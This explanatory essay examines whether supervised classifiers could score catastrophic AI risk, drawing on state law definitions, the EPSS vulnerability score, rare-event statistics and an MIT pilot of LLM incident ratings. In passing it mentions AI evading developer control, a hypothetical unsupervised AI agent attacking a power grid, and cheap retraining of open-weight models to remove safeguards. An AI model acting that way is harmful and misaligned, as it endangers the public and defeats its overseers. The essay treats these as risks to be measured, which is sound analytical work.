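# Supervised Classifiers for Catastrophic AI Risk and the Ground Truth They Would Need

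## What would a catastrophic-risk classifier be asked to predict?

A classifier is a program that sorts or scores cases, such as by marking an email as spam or giving a borrower a 4% chance of default. A supervised classifier learns to do this from past cases already labeled with the right answer. A classifier for catastrophic AI risk would take a description of an AI system, or of an incident involving one, and score the danger of large-scale disaster. Regulators and developers would have a use for that score. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls for institutions to act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of AI risks, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess catastrophic risk from their models. Whether the score would be meaningful depends first on exactly what the classifier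 is asked to predict.

### How a supervised classifier works

Suppose an insurer wants to predict which houses will catch fire. It has one year of records on 5,000 houses. Each record contains features, which are measured facts such as the age of the wiring and the heating fuel, and a label, "fire" or "no fire", which the classifier learns to reproduce. In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weight of each feature until the classifier's scores fit the recorded fires in 4,000 of the records. The insurer then scores the other 1,000 houses and compares the scores with what happened to them. Because a classifier can memorise the cases it was trained on, the insurer needs this held-out test to tell whether it has learned anything that applies to other houses.

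The target is the exact quantity that the score should estimate, including its unit, outcome and time window. In this example, it is the probability that one house has a fire within one year. If 100 of the 5,000 houses had a fire in one year, the base rate (how often the outcome occurs in a defined population over a defined period) is 2% a year. A program that gave every house a score of 2% would have good calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but its scores would not distinguish one house from another. Discrimination is the ability to rank the houses that burn above those that do not. Doubling every score from a program that is good at both would leave its discrimination unchanged but make its probabilities too high.

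The insurer can trust its labels because they come from the fire brigade's log, which is kept independently of the classifier. Such an independent record of the outcome is called ground truth. In a newly built town nothing has burned yet, so the insurer sends inspectors to grade each house's fire hazard from 1 to 5 and uses the grades as labels. These are proxy labels, measurable substitutes for something nobody can observe. They may lack reliability, meaning that two inspectors could give the same house different grades. They may also lack construct validity, the degree to which the grades capture fire hazard rather than, say, general shabbiness. Inspectors who all mistake peeling paint for a fire hazard could agree perfectly and still be wrong. A classifier trained on their grades could do very well on a held-out test, because the same inspectors graded the held-out houses and the test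 only measures how well it predicts their grades.

A catastrophic-risk classifier starts without labeled examples of catastrophes, and even proxy labels are harder to assign correctly than they look. In *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken 2021), more than 360 survey respondents used four frameworks to classify real AI systems from short descriptions. The best frameworks produced more than twice the share of consistent and accurate classifications that the worst one did. Respondents classified a system's autonomy better when the levels were "action", "decision" and "perception" than when they were "high", "medium" and "low". They were classifying existing systems and did not have to predict anything.

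### Risk as probability and severity

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. But the product loses information. A one-in-ten chance of killing ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million both come to one expected death, and hardly anyone would manage them in the same way.

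One remedy is to keep the whole distribution over severity. In work connected with MIT's FutureTech group, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts and had each one spread 100 points over five levels of severity. The other is to fix a severity threshold in advance and predict only the probability of exceeding it. In a classifier, the word "catastrophic" sets that threshold, which turns a continuum of harm into a yes-or-no label.

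### Rating harm, estimating risk, flagging text

The phrase "risk classifier" covers at least three kinds of program that have little in common. The first rates the harm that an incident caused. The deaths and losses have already happened, but they are hard to count and to weigh against each other. The second estimates the chance that a system will contribute to a future catastrophe, and the right answer won't be known for years. The third flags dangerous text, such as a message asking for instructions for growing a pathogen.

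People can check the labels used for flagging. Three virologists given the message can tell, the same afternoon, whether it asks for such instructions, so developers can measure their filters properly, and the results may be very good. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, claims in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that few harmful actions escape the best monitors when developers apply them to a user's requests, the model's replies and the conversation as a whole.

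Even taken at face value, that is not an estimate of catastrophic risk. If a filter catches 99% of 10,000 dangerous requests in a year, a hundred get through. They may all come from curious students, or twenty may come from one competent group with a laboratory, and the filter's test results would be the same in both cases. Whether anyone dies depends on the senders' skill, materials and intent, and on the police, none of which appear in the message. The filter also classifies single messages, whereas a risk estimate covers a whole system over years. A filter's accuracy is better treated as a feature, one of the inputs to an estimate of the system's risk.

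A classifier could correctly rate the harm from every AI incident of the last decade and still be unable to predict which of next year's systems will cause a worse one.

### What counts as a catastrophe

California set a pattern in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53; the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI legislation. The law covers "frontier models", which it defines by the very large amount of computation that goes into training them. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

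- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form outside such models, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not property damage. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical. Company documents also use the California definition, because the state's law requires large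 developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk in this sense. Casper and his co-authors borrowed the thresholds to define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident.

Saeri and colleagues set the threshold much higher. Their catastrophic level begins above 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss, and it also includes intangible harms such as global democratic collapse. MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which covers ten kinds of harm. The experts were told to use the highest level that any one kind reached.

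The same event can be a positive example for a classifier under one definition and a negative example under the other. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent running without supervision attacks the control systems of a regional electricity grid in winter. The power stays off for nine days, 200 people die, and property damage comes to $4 billion. Under the California definition, either the deaths or the damage would be enough to make this a catastrophe, provided that the risk was foreseeable. On the MIT scale, the deaths, the property damage and the regional infrastructure collapse all fall in level four, "severe". The highest level reached is therefore four, and the event is not a catastrophe. To reach level five, it would need 5,000 times as many deaths or 25 times as much damage.

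The MIT definition has higher thresholds than the California one, but it also counts harms that the California one excludes. For example, many thousands of separate AI-assisted frauds, each directed by a human criminal, might together cost $150 billion over five years. That total would be catastrophic on the MIT experts' scale, which has no single-incident rule. It would not be catastrophic under the California definition, because the losses did not come from a single incident and no model acted unsupervised. The definitions also weigh lives against money differently. California's thresholds equate one death or serious injury with $20 million of damage, while the MIT thresholds equate one death with $100,000. Nobody drafted either pair of thresholds as an exchange rate, but a classifier trained on the resulting labels would learn one.

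The thresholds have also changed between drafts. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths, and the National Law Review reports that New York's earlier text required 100 or more people dead or seriously injured. An incident with 70 deaths and modest property damage would have changed its label between drafts. Saeri and colleagues raised their own financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion during piloting, because estimates already put the annual damage from some of the risks above $10 billion. The draft scale might therefore have given a classifier positive examples to learn from, but the revision removed them. It also left a financial loss of $50 billion without a level. The team warns that entries within one level may not be equally severe, since authoritarian lock-in might belong beside 100 million deaths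 rather than 1 million. An earlier forecasting tournament, which they cite for comparison, used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

A low threshold matches what a state emergency agency has to deal with, and events just above it should be less rare than those just above a high one. A high threshold reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms on a civilisational scale. The choice depends on what the classifier is for, so data can't settle it, and someone has to make it before labelling begins.

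### One target written out in full

The state laws define an outcome. They attach no number to "foreseeable and material" and no period in which the harm must occur, so they do not yet give a classifier a quantity to estimate. A complete target might read as follows:

> The classifier estimates the probability that model M will contribute materially, before 1 March 2032, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The estimate is for the version released on 1 March 2027, available only through its developer's paid service with the filters and customer checks of that date. The model contributes materially if an independent inquiry finds that, without it, the incident would probably not have happened or would have stayed below both thresholds.

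If the prediction doesn't specify the version, nobody can tell whether the score still applies after an update that keeps the product's name, or whether it covers agents that other firms have built on the model. Without a specified outcome, readers have to decide for themselves whether the grid attack is a positive or a negative.

Deployment conditions are easy to leave out, and estimates made without them may not be comparable. Saeri and colleagues asked experts for estimates under two scenarios, one with current practices and one with "pragmatic" mitigations. They kept both descriptions short to avoid anchoring the experts on arbitrary figures, and they acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different sets of policies. If so, an average of the answers mixes estimates of different things.

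A risk score can vary several-fold if its time window isn't specified. For a system with a steady 1% chance of catastrophe per year, the correct score is 1% over one year, about 5% over five years and about 26% over thirty. Saeri and colleagues chose five years because it is near enough for experts to extrapolate from visible trends and far enough off to allow for a jump in capability. Long windows also delay a classifier's "no" labels, and the one for model M becomes final only in March 2032.

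Causal attribution is probably the hardest part to define. Suppose an attacker plans with one company's model, writes malicious code with a second company's and translates messages with a third's, and could have replaced any of them with a rival product. The disaster produces three positive labels if any use counts as a contribution, but none if a model counts only when the disaster would not have happened without it, as in the target above. California's wording, "materially contribute", falls somewhere between the two. California also excludes publicly accessible information, so the label can depend on what the attacker could have found in public sources.

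### Users, safeguards and surroundings

The target includes the long clause about the paid service because a model by itself has no fixed level of risk. Two copies of the same parameters should get different scores if one is behind a guarded service and the other is on a public download page. Casper contrasts closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters on their own machines and can filter requests, watch accounts and cut off users, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without these controls. Casper says that retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards or improve its harmful skills costs a few thousand dollars at most, and reports that a keyword search on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, finds about 15,000 models that other users have already retrained not to refuse requests.

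Casper points out that a model that can help with legitimate virology experiments can probably also help with harmful ones, so its risk also depends partly on who has access. Saeri and colleagues observe that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another. The experts' average probability of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities fell from about 22% to 12% when the scenario included mitigations. Aiken's respondents evidently needed this kind of information too, because their classifications varied more when a system's description gave no specific use.

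A model's surroundings also change while the model stays the same. A grid operator that can switch to manual control might recover from the hypothetical attack in an hour. Casper expects open models to stay about six months behind closed ones, so an attacker who needed a closed model in January may have a free substitute by the summer. Under the strict test of attribution, the closed model would then no longer be a cause. Each row in the training data must therefore describe a system in a particular deployment over a particular period. A classifier given only a model's size and test results would score the guarded service and the free download the same.

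## What does a working risk classifier need, and what is missing when no catastrophe has occurred?

Computer security already has a supervised risk score that works. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each publicly listed software vulnerability within the next 30 days. A vulnerability is a flaw that gives an attacker a way in, such as one that lets a stranger run code on a company's mail server. The public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), grew by 25,068 entries in 2022. Companies fix only about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, so they have to choose which to fix first.

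### How EPSS learns, and how well it does

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the score, which was built with advice from more than 170 practitioners and researchers. The labels come from four organisations that run intrusion detectors and decoy machines around the world and log the days on which somebody tries to exploit a particular vulnerability. Between July 2016 and December 2022 they logged attempts against 12,243 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities on the list, or 6.4%. Any attempt counts as a positive, even if it fails or the machine under attack never had the flaw. The model's 1,477 features include the software's maker, the wording of the description, the number of recent mentions on Twitter and whether anyone has published code that exploits the flaw. The features for published exploit code were the strongest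 group.

The first version predicted whether a vulnerability would be exploited in the year after it was published. Users pointed out that they plan repairs a month at a time, and the second version switched to 30 days. To test the third version, Jacobs and colleagues trained it on twelve months of data ending in October 2022, scored every vulnerability as it stood on 1 December, and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts of the next 30 days.

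They report two measures. Efficiency is the share of a company's fixed vulnerabilities that attackers then target. Coverage is the share of targeted vulnerabilities that the company has fixed. Statisticians call these precision and recall. If a company fixes 100 vulnerabilities and attackers target 60 of them, its efficiency is 60%. If attackers targeted 150 in all, its coverage is 40%.

The usual alternative to EPSS is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 and is not trained on outcomes. An analyst answers set questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account on the machine and how much a successful attack would expose, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a score. According to the EPSS developers, a company that fixed every vulnerability with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of those attacked in December 2022, but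 it would have had to fix 58.1% of the whole list. Fixing everything that EPSS scored at 0.088 or above would have given the same coverage and meant fixing only 7.3% of the list. The fourth version of EPSS did about as well, according to *Introducing EPSS v4*, an announcement by Empirical Security, the company that now develops the score. It puts efficiency, the share of fixed vulnerabilities that were attacked, at about 6% for the CVSS rule and 47% for an EPSS threshold with roughly the same coverage.

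All these comparisons come from EPSS's developers, and they favor EPSS because CVSS measures how bad an exploit would be rather than whether one will happen. Even so, the gap is very large, and the test used outcomes from after the training period.

Jacobs and colleagues also find the score well calibrated. They report a Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, of 0.0162 and call it objectively very low. It is low partly because attacks are rare. About 4% of the listed vulnerabilities were attacked that month, so a program that gave each a probability of 4% would have a Brier score of about 0.04.

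### Defects in the labels

The sensors mostly detect attacks by their signatures, so an attack for which nobody has written a signature gets no label. They are usually on the public edges of networks, where they are unlikely to detect attacks on medical devices, cars or industrial controls. They also cannot distinguish a criminal from a security researcher running a scan. Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers account for little of the activity, but they cannot reliably estimate the share.

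A negative label therefore only means that no sensor logged an attack. The developers explain in their FAQ that a vulnerability is either known to be under attack or its status is unknown, a point that Mell and Spring (2025) reprint in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*. When the developers tried adding past exploitation as a feature, the model learned to give very low scores to every vulnerability without a recorded attack, including any whose attacks the sensors had missed, so they left the feature out.

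In a white paper for NIST, the US standards agency, Mell and Spring criticise EPSS for scoring vulnerabilities too low when attackers have already exploited them. This happens because the model does not use the sensors' history as an input. Mell and Spring accept that this is by design, and according to the FAQ, evidence of exploitation should override the score, but they conclude that companies should not use EPSS alone. They propose also calculating the probability that someone has already exploited a vulnerability, by multiplying together the chances of escaping attack in each past 30-day window and subtracting the product from one. A flaw in one WordPress plugin scored no higher than 0.16 in any of its 20 windows, but its combined probability was 0.70. They don't know how accurate such figures are, because there are no public data to check them against.

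*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from an independent test. It examined the monthly scores of the 1,226 vulnerabilities in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities before each was added. Only 19.9% had ever reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The paper concludes that EPSS often fails to flag exploited vulnerabilities in advance. However, 0.5 is a strict threshold, since a score of 0.2 is already a strong warning when about 4% of vulnerabilities come under attack in a month.

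Their result is consistent with the developers' own data. The sensors logged attempts against almost 8,000 vulnerabilities in December 2022, compared with 12,243 over the full six and a half years. Most of a month's positives are almost certainly vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting, so the developers' test mainly measures how well the model recognises continuing attacks. Predicting a first attack is harder, and a catastrophic-risk classifier would have to predict a first catastrophe.

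EPSS version 4 widened the labels to include malware activity and detections on individual machines. Version 5, released on 15 June 2026, mostly changed the model. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* lists better modelling methods, a new calibration and a better program for recognising published exploit code. The company reports that performance on the same data rose from 0.514 to 0.633, on a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Version 3 scored 0.779 on a similar measure, but against different labels, so that figure is not comparable. In its press release of 13 May, Empirical Security (2026) says it trained version 5 partly to prepare for a flood of new vulnerabilities it expected after the arrival of Anthropic's AI model Mythos. Individual scores changed a lot. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one vulnerability's score rising from 0.04% to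 0.71% on release day, presumably because the model had changed, since the score had hardly moved in the previous two months.

### The conditions behind its success

EPSS can work with poor labels because it has so many of them and its developers can correct it so often. Its outcome is crude but definite, since a sensor either logged an attempt or didn't, and no inquiry has to decide whether a vulnerability "materially contributed" to anything. Empirical Security counts about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month. Because all the vulnerabilities are in a numbered list, the developers also know how many have no recorded attack.

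EPSS also has a short horizon, so its developers can check every prediction a month later. The target for model M in the previous section takes five years to resolve, enough time for EPSS to go through about sixty rounds of prediction and checking. Even a good model needs these repeated checks. According to Empirical Security, version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years before version 4 replaced it.

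Converting a short-term probability into a long-term one requires an assumption that the short-term data can't test. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared scores for equipment in an electricity grid, where EPSS gives very low probabilities because criminals find it hard to profit from such equipment. To get yearly figures, they made what they call a naive assumption that each 30-day probability stays constant all year, which turns 1% into about 11.5%.

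A catastrophic-risk classifier could meet some of these conditions. Its designers could define a specific outcome, and a regulator could keep a register of AI systems. The designers could also shorten the horizon to a month to get more examples, but until a catastrophe occurs, all of those examples will be negatives, and nobody can supply the positives the classifier needs.

### Testing a classifier on negatives alone

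Suppose a regulator has five years of records on ten AI systems, and all 50 system-years are labeled "no catastrophe". A program that always answers "no" would be right all 50 times. On the EPSS data for December 2022, the same program would have been right about 96% of the time without identifying any exploited vulnerabilities, which is why Jacobs and colleagues avoid accuracy as a measure.

Discrimination is undefined when there are no positive cases. It is usually measured as the fraction of all pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive has the higher score. Fifty negatives and no positives make no pairs, so the result is zero divided by zero. Coverage is also zero divided by zero, and efficiency is zero for any program that ever raises an alarm.

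Calibration can still be calculated when the records contain no catastrophe, but the program that predicts the lowest risk always gets the best score, whatever the true risk. A program that gives every system a 1% chance of catastrophe gets a Brier score of 0.0001, while one that gives every system a 0% chance gets a perfect score of 0.

Training has the same problem. Logistic regression, a standard learning algorithm, adjusts the weights of the features to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If all the labels are negative, it can always improve the fit by pushing every score closer to zero. The features don't help, because a model that leaves out whether a system can design a pathogen fits the 50 records just as well as one that includes it.

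### What a clean record can rule out

Fifty system-years without a catastrophe still say something about the overall rate. Suppose that every system-year has the same probability *p* of a catastrophe and that all are independent. The chance of getting through *n* of them without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same multiplication that Mell and Spring used for their 30-day windows. By convention, statisticians set the upper limit at the value of *p* for which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

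(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 50 system-years, it gives an upper limit of 6% a year, or 5.8% without the approximation. The true rate may be zero, but if it were above 6%, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in 50 system-years would be less than one in twenty. A rate of 6% a year gives about a one-in-four chance of catastrophe over model M's five-year window. We therefore can't use this record to distinguish a system that will never cause a catastrophe from one with a one-in-four chance of causing one in that window.

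Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 a year requires about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe. With 100 advanced systems in service at any time, that would take 300 years.

A classifier has to give different systems different scores, so an overall rate is not enough. If the regulator divides the 50 system-years equally among ten kinds of system, each kind has five system-years without a catastrophe, which is compatible with a catastrophe rate as high as 45% a year. This limit is the same for all ten kinds, so the record gives no reason to rank one above another.

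Even the 6% limit is too low, because the system-years are not independent. A system that could not help anyone build a weapon in its first year probably couldn't in its second either, so five years of one system may be closer to one trial than to five. Counting ten trials instead of fifty raises the limit to 26%. The systems are not independent of each other either. Several products may run on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses, and all of them are exposed to the same few people who would want to commit a mass killing. If the only competent group spent those five years in prison, their imprisonment explains the clean records of all ten systems, and it ends when they are released. At the extreme, the 50 system-years amount to a single trial, and the limit is 95%. Mell and Spring similarly warn that their own formula could amplify small errors if the scores it multiplies are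 not independent.

Two further problems affect the count. Later systems may differ from those in the record, a problem called distribution shift. Some of the "no" labels could also be wrong. Investigators would almost certainly notice an attack that killed more than 50 people, but they might easily miss that the attackers had used a chatbot to plan it.

### Priors and reference classes

A regulator who wants a single estimate of the annual catastrophe rate has to combine the record with a prior, which is a view of how probable each possible rate is before looking at the record. The arithmetic is easy if the prior is a beta distribution, which works like adding *a* imaginary system-years that ended in catastrophe and *b* that did not. After *n* real system-years without a catastrophe, the estimated annual rate is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*).

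| Imaginary cases (*a*, *b*) | Estimate with no data | After 50 clean system-years | After 30,000 clean system-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 1.9% | 0.0033% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0.98% | 0.0017% |
| 1, 99 | 1% | 0.67% | 0.0033% |
| 1, 9,999 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0025% |

The priors in the top two rows are textbook choices for someone who claims to know nothing about the rate, yet their estimates differ by a factor of two after 50 system-years. The prior in the bottom row represents an initial belief that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and 50 system-years without one barely change that belief. The highest estimate in the 50-year column is nearly 200 times the lowest, although all four use the same evidence. With 30,000 independent system-years, the four estimates would agree to within a factor of two, and the choice of prior would hardly matter.

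The value of *n* is also open to choice, because it depends on the reference class, the set of cases one treats as comparable. This choice matters even when the cases come from a numbered list. For 16 January 2025, Mell and Spring calculated that attackers had probably exploited 14.6% of all the vulnerabilities on the list, but 1.5% of those published since March 2023. Older flaws have had longer to attract attackers, and the older data also contain more errors.

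For AI the range is far wider. If the class is every product that uses machine learning, including spam filters and film recommendations, it might contain ten million system-years, and the rule of three would put the limit at 3 in 10 million a year. If the class is AI agents that can work for days without supervision, it might contain two system-years, with a limit of 78%. Widening the class to powerful technologies in general would add positives, because single accidents involving chemical plants and aircraft have killed more than 50 people.

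A classifier is supposed to learn from data which features matter. EPSS learned from thousands of attacked vulnerabilities that published exploit code was a strong signal, while most of its features carried little weight. Without any catastrophes to use as positive examples, whoever chooses the reference class has to decide which features matter. Most people would say that spam filters don't belong in the class, because they can't do the things that make an advanced model dangerous. That theory may well be right, but the classifier hasn't learned it from data.

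### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some catastrophes would kill everyone who could record them, so nobody will ever compile a data set that includes human extinction, however high the risk was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this gap an "anthropic shadow" and argue that it leads people to underestimate such risks. The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that it produces no such bias.

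If 1,000 planets each face a 10% annual chance of extinction and another 1,000 face a 0.1% chance, about 5 of the dangerous planets and 951 of the safe ones will still have inhabitants after 50 years. No survivor's history will include an extinction. This clean record misleads survivors on the five dangerous planets, who will badly underestimate their risk if they estimate it from their history. But a survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on can apparently still learn from it. Her odds of living on a safe planet were even at the start, and they are now about 190 to 1, because 951 of the 956 surviving planets are safe.

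The dispute is about whether she may count her own survival as evidence. On one view she may not, because she could not have observed anything else, so the observation is equally probable on both kinds of planet and should leave the odds even. The usual reply is that a prisoner who survives fifty marksmen firing at him could not have observed his own death either, yet he should still suspect that they missed on purpose. This reply is convincing when the two kinds of planet start out equally common and equally populated. It is less secure when rival theories also imply different numbers of observers across all of history, because philosophers have no agreed method for that case.

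Observation selection hardly affects a classifier built on the definitions now in use, because an incident that kills 60 people, or even a million, leaves billions of others to record it. It becomes a serious problem only if the target is extinction or something close to it, and then it adds to the problem of having no positive examples.

### Making up for the missing positives

One standard remedy for rare outcomes is oversampling, which repeats the few positives in the training data so that they have more influence on the classifier. This can help a bank that has 40 frauds among 100,000 payments. A regulator with no catastrophes has nothing to repeat, and the variants that create new positives by blending existing ones need at least two. Oversampling also distorts the probabilities. A classifier trained on equal numbers of frauds and honest payments will overstate the chance of fraud until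 someone rescales its scores to the true base rate. Nobody can make that correction for AI catastrophes because their base rate is unknown.

Synthetic positives are invented examples of AI catastrophes, so they don't require a real one. Experts or a language model could write 500 detailed scenarios in which an AI system causes a disaster, and a classifier could learn to tell these systems from the real, so far harmless ones. If the writers worry mostly about biology and 400 of the scenarios involve a pathogen, the classifier will learn to treat knowledge of biology as the main danger sign. It may separate held-out scenarios from real systems almost perfectly, but that only measures how well it has learned the writers' opinions. Its scores also can't be read as probabilities of catastrophe, because the writers chose the share of positives in the data.

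Invented examples can train a text filter, because a made-up request for dangerous instructions is still a request for dangerous instructions. Invented catastrophes don't provide the same ground truth, because it is uncertain whether a system with the described features would have caused one. Simulations can sometimes provide evidence that it would. Engineers can simulate the collapse of a bridge that has never collapsed, because they have measured the strength of steel and the weight of lorries. For AI, someone would first have to measure the precursors, the observable steps that lead to a disaster.

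Anomaly detection needs no positive examples. The program learns what ordinary cases look like and flags whatever is unlike them. But unusual systems aren't necessarily dangerous. The detector would flag a program that translates Old Norse, and it could miss a model that helps an attacker, because that model may be the most widely used one on the market. It would also flag every model larger than all earlier ones, which a regulator could identify without a detector. Banks and security teams get good results from anomaly detection because an investigator looks into each alarm and finds out, usually within days, whether there was a theft or a break-in. A regulator who looked into an alarm about model M might find many reasons to worry, but would still have to wait until March 2032 to learn whether the alarm was false.

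## Can severity ratings of past AI incidents serve as labels?

There have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, but there are many records of smaller harms. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative, lists incidents in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone, such as crashes of automated cars, deepfake investment scams and false accusations of fraud. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of about 1,600 of these incidents on a scale that runs up to "catastrophic". A classifier could learn from these ratings which features of an incident are associated with worse harm, and its designers might hope that the same pattern holds at the top of the scale, where examples are few or missing.

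### From news report to severity score

Volunteers submit reports, mostly news articles, to the database, and editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. For the Tracker, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) then reads each incident's reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool Mylius built for this, which calls the model twice per incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports and lists the harms they mention. In the second, it rates each harm's severity from that list alone. Mylius withheld the original articles from the second call because he found that their commentary contributed to wrong ratings.

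The scale adapts a framework from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It at first covered ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy infringement, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now rates thirteen, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation. The initiative's *Incident Timeline* uses the highest rating in any category as the overall severity. That treats a 4 for privacy as equal to a 4 for physical harm, though Mylius expressly does not claim that they are equivalent.

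The lowest rating, 1 or "negligible", is a bigger problem for training. It includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being rated, so a 1 may mean that somebody looked for harm and found none, or that no journalist asked. In some categories, almost every incident is rated 1. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scored above 1 for direct environmental damage, and a classifier can't learn from one example what makes environmental damage worse.

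Mylius's spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. Two points is half the range of the scale. Differences were more common for harms whose severity must be judged from the wording of the reports than for harms that can be counted.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful comparison. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports of ten incidents, one from each of the Tracker's seven risk domains and a second from each of the three most common domains. They followed the instructions written for the model and used no outside information. Each reviewer independently gave every incident ten severity ratings and a risk level under the EU AI Act, and classified its cause, domain and subdomain. The reviewers then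 discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each item.

The team compared these consensus labels with the answers of eight models: Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time.

For ratings with a natural order, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Suppose reviewers A and B rate ten incidents from 1 to 3, with these results:

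| | B gives 1 | B gives 2 | B gives 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A gives 1** | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| **A gives 2** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **A gives 3** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

They agree on seven incidents. Of the other three, two differ by one level and one differs by two levels. Squaring the differences and adding them gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. If B had kept the same seven 1s, two 2s and one 3 but handed them out at random, the total would have averaged 8.8. Kappa compares the two totals:

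κ = 1 − 6/8.8 = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Kappa is low in this example despite 70% raw agreement because nearly all the agreement is on incidents that both reviewers considered trivial. Each reviewer gave a 3 to only one incident, and they chose different ones. Kappa is also sensitive to a single rating here. It would have been 0.69 if B had given a 1 instead of a 3 to the incident that A rated 1.

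In the pilot, the two human reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.31 for harm severity ("fair" by a common convention) and 0.56 for EU AI Act risk level ("moderate"), which is a legal category and not a measure of harm. The severity figure is based on 100 pairs of ratings, though the ten pairs for each incident came from the same two people reading the same articles. The risk level figure is based on ten pairs.

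Several models matched or beat 0.31 on severity without any changes to their instructions. Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 scored highest. On the EU risk level, Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B all had negative kappas, meaning they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. With only ten incidents, a negative kappa can itself occur by chance, and all four models may have had trouble with the same definitions, so this is weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

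The team also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 repeated its answer 94% of the time on average across the five classifications. Haiku 4.5, one of the models that agreed best with the humans on severity, was the least consistent, at 69%.

### Why matching the reviewers is not accuracy

The MIT team concludes that classification by language models has "comparable accuracy to the human baseline", but it measured agreement rather than accuracy. The two reviewers agreed so poorly that at least one of them must be wrong about many of the ratings, and a model that does as well as they do may be wrong just as often.

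The comparison also favors the models slightly. The human figure compares one reviewer with another, while the model figure compares a model with a consensus, which should contain less error than either reviewer's ratings. Roughly speaking, if each reviewer's rating is the true severity plus random error, and the consensus is the average of the two, a third reviewer of the same quality would score about 0.38 against the consensus. A model that scored 0.31, the same as the human baseline, would therefore be a little worse than a human reviewer.

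Neither figure measures errors in the articles. If every newspaper wrote that one person died and the coroner later found three deaths, both reviewers and all eight models would give the same wrong rating, because the pilot's rules limited them to the reports. The ground truth for realised severity, the harm an incident actually caused, is in sources such as hospital records, court findings and insurance claims, which nobody in the pilot consulted.

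After the poor results on the EU risk level, the team asked Opus 4.6 to study the models' reasoning, especially where they had departed from the consensus, and to suggest five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the clarifications combined, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five classifications. But the clarifications were based on errors the models had made on the same ten incidents, so the result probably overstates how well Opus 4.6 would do on new ones.

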